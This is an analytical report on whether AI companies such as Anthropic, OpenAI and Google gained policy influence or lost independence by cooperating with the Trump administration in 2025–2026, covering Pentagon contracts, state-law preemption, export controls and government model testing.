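# Did Accommodating the Trump Administration Gain Safety-Minded AI Companies Influence or Cost Them Independence?

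## The companies, the administration and the terms of the question

When Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, a few American companies were building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Several of them say such systems could one day cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping their makers' control. The new administration wanted AI built quickly and regulated lightly. Each company therefore had to decide how far to praise, supply and obey the administration, and how openly to disagree with it. People who favour cooperation expect it to give the companies a say in policy. Critics expect the companies to give up the freedom to refuse and to object, and to get little in return.

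### The six companies

Anthropic makes the Claude models. Siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had both worked at OpenAI, founded it in 2021, and it listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). OpenAI, run by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Google builds its Gemini models at its laboratory Google DeepMind. Microsoft sells AI through its cloud service and office software and owns a large stake in OpenAI. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has released many of its models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now goes by SpaceXAI, and Musk has agreed to rename it SpaceXSI because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence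 Force'*. This report calls it xAI.

A "safety-minded company" is a developer that publicly treats catastrophic AI risk as serious and has published rules for managing it. All six companies have published such rules, and a 2025 California law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to do so. Only the first criterion can therefore distinguish among the six, and people disagree about which of them meet it.

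Anthropic is the company most often called safety-minded, including by itself. In a company statement in October 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "products we will not build and risks we will not take", and cited Anthropic's support for SB 53 and its refusal to sell AI services to Chinese-controlled firms. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, called it the industry's "self-appointed safety leader". Even the federal judges who ruled against the company in September 2026 had "no reason to doubt" its "noble intentions", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, strongly doubts those intentions. He argues that Anthropic's warnings help it win rules that hurt its competitors, and that it revised its own safety commitments while it grew rich.

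OpenAI and Google DeepMind can also reasonably be called safety-minded. In 2023 their heads signed the same one-sentence statement as Amodei, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Musk has warned about AI for years, so xAI qualifies under a generous reading. Microsoft and Meta are most useful as comparisons, since they deal with the same administration but talk less about catastrophe.

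### What the administration wanted

Three days into his term, Trump ordered his officials to write an AI strategy within 180 days. According to a summary by CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, his science adviser Michael Kratsios, his AI and crypto adviser David Sacks, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote it. The White House published it as the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The law firm Katten (2025) counted over 90 federal actions in it. McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* (2025) described the plan's goals as nonbinding, so a company that got wording it wanted into the plan had not yet changed a policy.

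The plan's main theme was speed. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page lists quicker permits for chip factories and energy projects, a larger electric grid, and secure data centres for the military. Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan, on permits for data centres, on exporting American AI, and against "woke AI" in the federal government (Arnold & Porter, *America's AI Action Plan*, 2025).

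The administration also wanted federal employees to use the companies' products. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (2025), which buys for federal agencies, announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1.

The administration wanted few state rules. Federal law or action can override state law, which is called preemption. Suppose Congress gave developers 30 days to report a serious incident and a state gave them 15. Full preemption would void the state's deadline. Floor preemption, a federal minimum that displaces only weaker state laws, would leave it in force. Members of Congress have proposed both. As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding new substantive duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed a floor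 instead, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so when Trump acted without Congress in December 2025, he put pressure on states by telling the Justice Department to challenge their AI laws and withholding some broadband money from states whose laws his officials judged "onerous".

The administration was promoting and restricting AI exports at the same time. The Action Plan called for selling American AI to allies as a full package. Export controls are federal limits on selling a technology abroad or giving foreigners access to it. In AI, they had mostly meant limits on advanced chips for China. In December 2025 the administration loosened those limits and agreed to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, as *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*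 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Six months later it applied export controls to AI models themselves, and to Anthropic's in particular. These controls can apply to a foreign employee in a California office, because giving that person access counts as an export.

In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including Anthropic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon later demanded an "all lawful uses" clause, which prevents a supplier from setting its own limits on legal uses of its model. By May 2026 it had agreements with other companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks, as Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter reported. Anthropic had insisted on two exceptions, for fully autonomous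 weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets the Pentagon bar a supplier's products from its own systems and from its contractors' defence work.

These aims shifted during 2026, largely because models got better at hacking, so pleasing the administration required something different than it had in 2025. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily submit new models for government testing, and ten days later the administration imposed the export controls on Anthropic. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the administration was now regulating powerful AI in a way it had earlier indicated it would not. Yet in September Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules,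 according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. Two weeks later he gathered technology executives to sign a voluntary framework for policing themselves, as Leong (2026) reported in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, does the testing. It examines frontier models for national-security risks, in some cases before release. It signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, under President Biden, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as MeriTalk reported. Officials also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit Trump's Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The administration has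 since renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, but most people still know it as CAISI.

CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. By November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its findings, and two former officials said that its staff had been told to report informally to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). These conditions affect how much a testing agreement is worth, because submitting a model to CAISI gives the government information that it may not act on.

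### Timeline

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2025 | Trump orders a national AI strategy | CSET |
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws | Broadband Breakfast |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan | Katten |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Broadband Breakfast |
| 27 February 2026 | Trump tells agencies to drop Anthropic; Hegseth announces the designation | Congressional Research Service |
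| 5 May 2026 | CAISI announces testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI | Axios |
| 12–30 June 2026 | The Commerce Department imposes, then lifts, export controls on two Anthropic models | Congressional Research Service |
| 27 August and 25 September 2026 | A California judge strikes down one Pentagon designation; a Washington appeals court upholds another | Congressional Research Service |
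| 29 September 2026 | Technology executives sign the voluntary self-regulation framework | Leong |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win both houses of Congress | Lau and colleagues |
| 3 December 2026 | Date set for a Senate hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, amid scrutiny of chip exports | Lau and colleagues |

### Accommodation, opposition, influence and independence

Accommodation means praising, supplying or complying with the administration while limiting or muting disagreement. Open opposition means publicly contesting an administration policy or refusing a government demand, whether in the press, legislatures, elections or court. Both terms describe acts rather than whole companies, since a company can supply one agency while suing another.

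Influence means a change in government policy that would not have happened without the company's action. Showing it requires a policy that changed, a company that had pushed for the change beforehand, and some reason to think that officials would not have made it anyway. Trump's testing order of June 2026 is a possible example. It asks for models 30 days before release, and officials had reportedly cut this from 90 days after lobbying, according to Chatham House. If a company's lobbyists caused the cut, that was influence, but it shortened the testing period and so may not have served safety.

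Access and praise are much easier to get than influence. On 15 September 2026 Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, spoke with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. A defence official then told The Straits Times that the Pentagon's stance on Anthropic "has not changed". Two weeks before that call, Lutnick had declared Anthropic "back on the right side", as Curi (2026) reported in *Lutnick*, but the Pentagon went on defending its blacklisting of the company in court.

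A contract brings a company money and may tie it to a customer without giving it any say over that customer's policy. The sums were also small for companies of this size. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million over two years. According to Congressional Research Service figures, that ceiling was about 1.4 percent of the $14 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic was on course for in February 2026.

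Independence means a company's freedom to refuse a use of its models, to criticise the government and to set its own safety rules. Changes in that freedom may show in the contract terms a company accepts, its public statements about particular policies, and successive versions of its safety rules. Silence is hard to interpret, because a company that never objects may agree with everything or may be afraid. A company that refuses and suffers for it has still exercised its independence, and loses it only if the consequences make it stop refusing.

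### The choice as an inequality

With those terms in hand, the case for cooperating comes down to one line. A company should cooperate if:

(chance of the desired policy with cooperation − chance without it) × value of the policy > cost of the concessions

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company wants mandatory testing of frontier models and values that policy at 100. It estimates a 30 percent chance of getting the policy if it cooperates and 20 percent if it does not, and it values the loss from its concessions at 6. Cooperation adds 10 percentage points, which are worth 10, so the company gains 4 overall. If cooperation adds only 5 points, the company ends up 1 worse off. It breaks even at 6 points, and nobody can measure a company's political influence precisely enough to tell 5 points from 10.

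The result also depends heavily on what "without it" means. The alternative to cooperating might be keeping quiet, or it might be a public campaign. If the campaign would have raised the chance to 28 percent by itself, cooperation adds only 2 points and the company has a net loss of 4. Refusal may also bring punishment, and the punishment a company avoids should be subtracted from the cost of its concessions. If refusing would have cost it 4 in lost business, the net cost of the concessions is 2, and the company gains 3 even in the 5-point case.

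Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone will value a good policy at far more than 100. At a value of 1,000, the same concessions need to make the policy less than one percentage point more likely to be worthwhile. By that reasoning, almost any amount of flattery would be justified. But this holds only if the concessions do little harm by the same standard. If the company gives up a safety rule or its willingness to warn the public, the harm grows with the stakes too.

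Filling in real numbers is harder still, because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic praised the AI Action Plan. If the plan contains measures that Anthropic wanted, the administration may have listened to the company, or it may have wanted the same things for its own reasons. Financial losses are hard to measure for the same reason. Anthropic says that the Pentagon's blacklisting lost it billions of dollars in business, as reported in Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Yet its annualised revenue went from $14 billion in February 2026 to more than $47 billion in May, and the day after Trump's order Claude was the most popular free iPhone app in the country, according to the Congressional Research Service. The company may have lost billions and still gained more, some of it because of the quarrel.

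Comparing companies is of limited help because they differ in much more than how they treat the president. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic*, an opinion column, contrasts Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, who courted Trump and benefited, with Amodei, who did not court him and was blacklisted. But Huang was asking an administration that favored exports for permission to export, while Amodei was asking it for regulation and tighter limits on chips. Huang would probably have done better even if both men had courted Trump equally. The capabilities of the companies' models also complicate the comparison. Anthropic's models alarmed officials because they were good at hacking, and OpenAI, which had made its own deal with the Pentagon, also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models in June, reportedly at the government's request.

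Every company accommodated the administration in some ways and opposed it in others. In his October 2025 statement, Amodei listed the Pentagon contract, the $1 offer and his praise for the Action Plan, but also defended his opposition to the ban on state laws and to chip sales to China. Altman and Musk, who were on better terms with the White House, endorsed Amodei's September 2026 call to pace AI development, the call that prompted Trump's "hoax" remark. Chatham House notes that Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency use its Mythos model in cyber operations while its lawyers fought the Pentagon in court. In June 2026 Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat*. By then the company had been suing his administration for three months and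 had just obeyed its export order, so either its opposition or its cooperation could explain the praise.

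## The case for working with the administration

Anthropic deliberately both cooperated with the administration and opposed it. Amodei explained this approach most fully in a statement he published in October 2025, after David Sacks attacked the company. He wrote it to correct what he called "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's positions. He argued that Anthropic and the administration wanted the same thing, and that managing AI's effects on society should be "a matter of policy over politics".

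### What Amodei offered and what he kept back

Most of the Anthropic statement describes help the company had already given the government. Besides the Pentagon contract and the $1 offer to federal agencies, Anthropic had Claude running on classified networks through partners such as Palantir, a data-analysis firm, and at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Amodei had attended an energy summit in Pennsylvania, where he and Trump "had a good conversation". Other Anthropic executives had gone to White House events on health care and AI education. The company had also praised the AI Action Plan, backed Trump's efforts to expand the energy supply, and put former senior Trump officials on an advisory council.

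Amodei then defended three disagreements. Anthropic had opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws because it offered no federal rule in their place. It had supported California's SB 53 because Congress was moving too slowly, and he pointed out that the law exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He also opposed selling advanced chips to China, which he considered a bigger threat to America's lead than any one state law. To show that Republicans shared some of these views, he cited the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium and, on chips, the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley. He wrote that Anthropic would say so when it agreed and "propose an alternative" when it disagreed.

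The company had done the same in a post on the day the Action Plan came out that July. It called the plan's emphasis on misuse and future risks "appropriate and excellent", and praised its support for CAISI and for research into how models work internally. In the same post, Anthropic objected to letting Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China, asked for mandatory transparency about safety testing, and called the moratorium "too blunt an instrument". Anthropic had been asking for government testing and tighter chip controls since March, as Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*.

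In the October statement, Amodei claims that Anthropic and the administration agree on many things. He does not claim to have changed a policy, which would be harder to show.

### Selective cooperation and deference

Amodei was describing selective cooperation, in which a company supplies and praises the government where it agrees, publicly names the policies it opposes, and refuses to do some things. A company that defers adopts the administration's aims as its own and mutes any remaining disagreement. Both approaches involve contracts, summits and compliments, so they can look identical for months, until the administration wants something the company thinks is wrong.

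OpenAI's early approach was close to deference. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said in Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) that the company's work was "intersecting with where the administration is going". OpenAI wanted preemption of state laws, investment in infrastructure and more federal use of AI, all of which the administration was already inclined to want. It also proposed that companies could voluntarily let a federal institute test their models in exchange for protection from state laws. Two years earlier, Altman had asked Congress for a licensing agency and independent audits. OpenAI may sincerely have changed its mind, since Lehane said companies like his had become "pretty comfortable" that they were deploying AI responsibly.

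Altman made a more principled case after OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal in February 2026, hours after the administration blacklisted Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, reported his answers to questions on X that weekend. Altman said that elected leaders "have the power" and that he was "terrified" of AI companies acting as if they outranked the government. He called good relations with the government "critical over the next couple of years", but he also called Anthropic's blacklisting "a very bad decision". He promised not to conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). By then he was cooperating selectively, though he was more willing than Amodei to let the government decide how it used his models.

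Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar shift. Two weeks before the inauguration, he wrote of a "golden opportunity" for American technology and warned against "heavy-handed regulations", as GeekWire reported. By July 2026 he was complaining in an interview of "regulation without transparent or complete rules" (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*). Smith thought officials had been right to act on a security risk in Anthropic's Fable 5 model, but said they lacked proper tools to do so. He supported the aim, criticised the method and suggested light rules instead, much as Amodei had said a company should.

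Of the four companies, Google came closest to deferring to the administration. Google's *Responsible AI*, a February 2025 post, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. When employees protested against a Pentagon contract in April 2026, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told them that the company had "proudly worked with defence departments" from its earliest days, according to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*. Google still says AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the contract gives it no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, so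 Google has no contractual means of enforcing that position.

### Only government can test for some dangers and bind everyone

A developer can check its own model for many faults, but it has more trouble judging whether the model would help someone build a weapon, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. It also cannot make its competitors run the same tests, and the public is hardly safer if one company holds back a dangerous model while another releases an equally dangerous one.

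The best reason for a safety-minded company to want a working relationship with Washington is that some safety measures require government action. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared slow political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a full day to say hello. He wanted the government to have legal power to block dangerous deployments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described this proposal as far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Altman has said close work with government safety institutes will matter more as models improve.

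But the need for government justifies accommodating this administration only if friendlier relations make officials more likely to write binding rules, or at least to act on what their tests find. There is little sign that they make binding rules more likely. In September 2026, Altman called the administration's review of OpenAI's Astra model "productive" in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). The review was voluntary, and the White House did not plan to publish the framework behind it. Congress still had not passed the basic rules Altman had expected after he testified in 2023.

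The administration did compel a developer in June 2026, when it used export-control law against Anthropic. That restricted only Anthropic's models and created no general standard. California had already passed a law that bound every large developer, and Anthropic had supported it while the administration was trying to discourage such laws.

The argument works better for testing, since a voluntary scheme depends on companies handing over their models. Even there, a company may not need to be on good political terms with the administration to cooperate on technical matters. TAG24's *White House and Anthropic CEO hold "productive" meeting amid legal feud* reported that Anthropic discussed its Mythos model with officials while it was suing the administration.

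### Officials listen to suppliers they trust

Officials who write AI policy often know less about the technology than the companies that sell it, so a trusted supplier may be able to explain a danger to them before they settle on a policy. Lehane said in March 2025 that he had been at the White House the week before and had met administration officials many times. A year later, in Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026), he said the companies needed contracts and light regulation, while the government needed their systems. If he is right, suppliers have some leverage, but it helps safety only if they use it for that purpose and officials are still open to persuasion.

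OpenAI had an unusually good chance to use its leverage when it replaced Anthropic at the Pentagon. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company asked the department to offer every AI lab the same terms and to try to settle its dispute with Anthropic. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon was still defending the designation in court that September.

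OpenAI did better on its own contract. Within days the Pentagon agreed to wording that forbids deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. The use of such data had reportedly been a major obstacle in Anthropic's talks, and OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, had just said the company could not protect against agencies buying it. This is perhaps the best evidence that a trusted supplier can get something an opponent cannot. But OpenAI was facing a customer boycott and staff protests, so public anger may have contributed as much as trust to the Pentagon's agreement. The new wording applied only to OpenAI's contract and did not change the Pentagon's wider policy.

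Trust may also matter less than having something the government wants. In April 2026 Amodei met Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent during Anthropic's lawsuits. The company had just announced Mythos and withheld it from the public because of its hacking abilities. In September Trump had dinner with Amodei while rejecting the safeguards Amodei was calling for, according to CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). The meetings gave Anthropic access rather than influence, but it got them without first becoming a trusted supplier.

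An administration tends to trust companies that already want what it wants. If it then grants their requests for data centres or fewer state laws, nobody learns whether it would have granted an unwelcome request for mandatory testing. A company that saves its goodwill for that request may also never make it.

### If a careful company leaves, a less careful one takes its place

According to the substitution argument, a careful company that turns down a government contract avoids taking part but makes the outcome worse, because the government still wants AI and buys it from a competitor with fewer safeguards. The argument works if a replacement is readily available, the replacement is less careful, and the careful company could keep its safeguards if it took the contract.

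Replacements were available in 2026. Anthropic had been the only large commercial AI maker whose models the Pentagon had approved, according to Fortune (2026), yet OpenAI had a deal within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, and xAI had already signed one. Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia also accepted similar terms. Anthropic had once been the substitute itself, since Altman said OpenAI had earlier turned down classified work "that Anthropic took" (Business Today, 2026).

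It is harder to establish whether the replacements were less careful. OpenAI claimed that its deal had more guardrails than Anthropic's, because its models would run only in the cloud, behind filters the company controlled, with cleared OpenAI staff involved. Mulligan said that Anthropic had relied on usage policies after removing or reducing some safeguards in its classified models. But Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called the company's additional restrictions "window dressing".

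Google's terms appear weaker. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, told Nolan that Google must remove technical safeguards if they prevent a lawful use the government wants. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence called the agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. OpenAI has published only part of its contract, so this comparison could change. For now it favours the substitution argument, because at least one company accepted looser limits after Anthropic left.

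However, Anthropic could not have stayed on its own terms, because the Pentagon was demanding that it drop its limits. In a hypothetical case where a careless supplier would do 10 units of harm and a careful one 4, the careful company prevents 6 by staying. If accepting the customer's terms raises its own harm to 9, it prevents only 1 and has given up its limits to do so. Technical safeguards could reduce that harm, as OpenAI claims they do, but only for as long as the customer lets the company keep them.

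Every company can argue that if it refuses, another will accept, and each acceptance makes that argument more persuasive to the next company. On the day of the break, Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that he shared Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. If Google and others had joined them, the Pentagon would have found Claude much harder to replace, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). OpenAI signed instead, and Google could later point out that it was not the only company to do so. A joint refusal might have failed anyway, because xAI had already agreed. But OpenAI and Google helped create the supply of substitutes that makes refusing look pointless.

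The speed of the replacement also weakens Altman's worry about companies overruling elected leaders. The Pentagon found another supplier the same day, although removing Claude from military systems would take months. Anthropic had declined to sell something on certain terms, but it could not stop the government from buying it elsewhere.

### A quarrel would make AI safety a partisan cause

Safety legislation will probably need votes from both parties. If Republicans come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, some will oppose safety bills regardless of what they contain. Amodei's October statement seems to be an attempt to prevent this. He quoted Vice President JD Vance approvingly, said that Anthropic hired from both parties, and cited a study by the conservative Manhattan Institute that found Claude less politically biased than most competing models.

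Trump showed how real the danger was in February 2026, when he called Anthropic "left-wing nut jobs" for its refusal in a dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons (Capacity, 2026). Neither limit was an obviously left-wing demand. Anthropic had by then spent months praising Trump's policies and supplying his government, but this did not protect it from a partisan attack once it refused something he wanted. The argument works only if a company's courtesy affects how politicians see the issue, and courtesy may matter much less than whether the company gives way.

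Disagreeing with the administration doesn't have to be partisan. Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium put it on the same side as 99 senators. But accommodation can look partisan. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave millions of dollars to support Trump in 2025. He describes himself as apolitical and wanted to encourage government support for AI while it was getting bad press, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE*. Democrats may not accept that description. A company can more easily convince them that it is nonpartisan if it has disagreed with Trump in public, because they would have to take its word for any private objections.

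## The case that accommodation costs independence

Many critics of accommodation do not object to selling AI to the government. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic and the Department of War*, praised Anthropic as the military's most enthusiastic supporter in the AI industry. These critics worry that each act of cooperation can make the next refusal harder, until a company never objects even though it is still free to.

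### Why one concession may bring a larger demand

Officials negotiating with a company do not know how much it will concede. If it drops a condition under pressure, they learn that pressure works and have reason to ask for more. The company then has to explain why it is resisting the new request after giving in to the last one.

In the earlier invented example, a company gained 10 from cooperating and lost 6 through concessions, for a net gain of 4. Suppose each concession creates a 50 percent chance of another demand, and yielding to that demand also loses the company 6. If the company keeps yielding, its expected losses are 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on, which add up to 12, so the net gain of 4 becomes a net loss of 2. Assuming a refusal would have gone unpunished, cooperating leaves the company worse off than refusing once the chance of another demand exceeds 40 percent.

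Critics of accommodation often cite Trump's treatment of law firms. In 2025 he issued executive orders punishing firms that had represented clients or causes he disliked. *Paul Weiss Deal With Trump Haunts Industry One Year Later* (Strom, 2026) reports that Paul Weiss settled first, for $40 million in free legal work, and that eight other firms later pledged a combined $900 million. They averaged about $112 million each, nearly three times what Paul Weiss pledged. The deals were unwritten, and Best Law Firms' *Trump's Campaign Against Big Law Isn't Over* warned that they may have left the firms open to further demands. But the settlements grew from one firm to the next, which is weaker evidence about what happens to a single firm that yields.

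Several senators saw a similar pattern at the Pentagon. Democrats Chris Van Hollen and Ed Markey pointed out in a letter published by Van Hollen's office that the department had awarded the AI contracts before applying the pressure. Senator Gary Peters said that officials had signed a contract with Anthropic and "now they're trying to break it", according to Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026). Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told The Argument in *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow* that Anthropic was "the first to get the buzzsaw" because it had been first onto the classified network. If he is right, Anthropic's early helpfulness exposed it to the demand.

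However, Anthropic had also done less than its competitors to please the president. Fortune (2026) described a playbook of flattery, donations and Trump-friendly hires. Mark Zuckerberg gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and Meta hired Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Anthropic made no similar hire. If concessions attracted demands, Meta should have been a more likely target than Anthropic, but Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic.

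Escalation would be clear if suppliers that accepted the "all lawful uses" clause later faced demands that went beyond it, while companies that refused did not. In June 2026, a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their tools, according to Chatham House. The Pentagon's demand had spread to other agencies after several companies accepted it. But some policy experts saw the directive as a response to the legal battle with Anthropic. If they are right, the escalation came from a company's refusal rather than from accommodation.

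### Dependence raises the price of refusing

A company that wins a government contract hires people and builds products for it, and its investors come to expect the revenue. The company may also need federal export licences and data centre permits. If it later refuses a government demand, it can put all of these at risk at once.

In the Miami Herald's *From oversight to coercion*, Clemson University philosopher Michael Gregory described Anthropic and OpenAI's position as a prisoner's dilemma. If both companies keep their safeguards, the safeguards might survive. If only one keeps them, the other gets the contracts, data and further government work. Neither can be sure the other will keep them, so both have reason to yield. Gregory adds that this differs from ordinary competition because the government maintains the incentives.

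This is less convincing for Anthropic, because the Pentagon contract was a small part of its revenue. Amodei (2026) said in his February refusal, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which is more than the contract was worth.

The designation put much more than the contract at risk. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official whom Mowshowitz quotes, warned that it could affect a large share of America's public companies and scare off investors. But the same threat would have worked on a company that had never sold to the Pentagon, as long as its customers had. Avoiding government contracts therefore protects a company less than the dependence argument implies.

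Companies could become more dependent on the government if they needed its permission to release a model. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that critics of the White House's testing plans fear officials would use such a power to block "woke" models or extract other favours. (The author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) This is awkward for safety advocates, many of whom want the government to have that power. Rob Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has long called for more oversight of AI, answered that a person can support public oversight and still oppose coercing a company into allowing mass surveillance.

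Comparing a company's refusals before and after its federal business grew would test whether dependence weakens its resistance. Microsoft is a counterexample so far, since it supplies the Pentagon but filed a court brief in March 2026 supporting Anthropic's request for a temporary restraining order (Microsoft, 2026).

### Companies may censor themselves

When officials punish one company, its competitors censor themselves without being told to. Executives guess which statements would provoke the same treatment and stop making them, and their staff learn what not to write down. Blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* that any American company not protesting loudly was "too scared they'll be next".

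Critics cited Amodei's conduct as an example. On the day of the blacklisting, he called OpenAI's Pentagon deal "safety theater" in an internal memo. After the memo leaked, he apologised for its tone and said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". In the same statement, he wrote that Anthropic was "very proud" of its work with the department and offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost during the transition. Techdirt's *Anthropic's Statement To The 'Department Of War' Reads Like A Hostage Note* argued that he was apologising for an accurate description, and that every technology company watching would learn to keep quiet.

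But Anthropic sued the government only days after the apology. In June it repeated its calls for a global pause in AI development, which Chatham House described as unacceptable to the administration. Other businesses were speaking up too. Axios' *Anthropic's Pentagon standoff signals a broader corporate pushback* (2026) reports that more than 60 Minnesota chief executives called for de-escalation after immigration agents killed two citizens, and that Steve Dowling, a former head of communications at OpenAI, thought companies were starting to "find their footing".

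The law firms offer better evidence of self-censorship. Thomas and Scarcella of Reuters found that dozens of major firms had scaled back free legal work, diversity programmes and lawsuits that might bring them into conflict with Trump. Only nine had made deals, which means many firms held back without one. This suggests that fear can silence a company whether or not it has a deal to protect.

Concern about investors can also keep a company quiet. When Anthropic prepared to list its shares, Mowshowitz thought its prospectus was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". 404 Media had already described Amodei's October 2025 statement as designed to calm investors. A company worried about its share price would probably talk less about AI danger in general, while one afraid of Trump would keep talking about danger but stop criticising his policies. The most direct evidence of that fear would be internal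 drafts in which someone removed a criticism to avoid offending the White House.

### Praise lends a company's reputation to the policy

If a company known for warning about AI risks endorses a policy, people who cannot judge the policy themselves may conclude that it is safe. That makes an endorsement from Anthropic more valuable to the White House than one from Nvidia. If the policy is weak, the endorsement makes it harder to argue for a stronger one.

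Critics made this complaint about the voluntary accord that Amodei and five other technology executives signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Two weeks earlier, Amodei had called for regulation of every American frontier company, with outside audits. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, pointed out that the accord did not mention slowing development, according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called the accord "deeply unimpressive" because it let companies define safety for themselves.

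Gregory fears a slower version of the same thing. He thinks small compromises across the industry "quietly reorient the definition of safety away from the public and toward the state", and he counts Anthropic's weakening of its own safety policy among them. On this view, a company's safety work can stay rigorous while increasingly serving officials who want controllable systems.

In defence of signing, the accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time", and Amodei can quote that to Congress. The other five executives might well have signed without him. His signature will have done harm if officials or legislators cite Anthropic's support as a reason not to pass binding rules, though the company's reputation will have made little difference if they would have rejected those rules anyway.

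### Favours can disappear, and so can the party that granted them

A favour granted by one official can end with a letter, while a law stays in force until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. For example, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos after weeks of negotiations, but the EU lost it within days under the short-lived export controls of June 2026, according to Chatham House.

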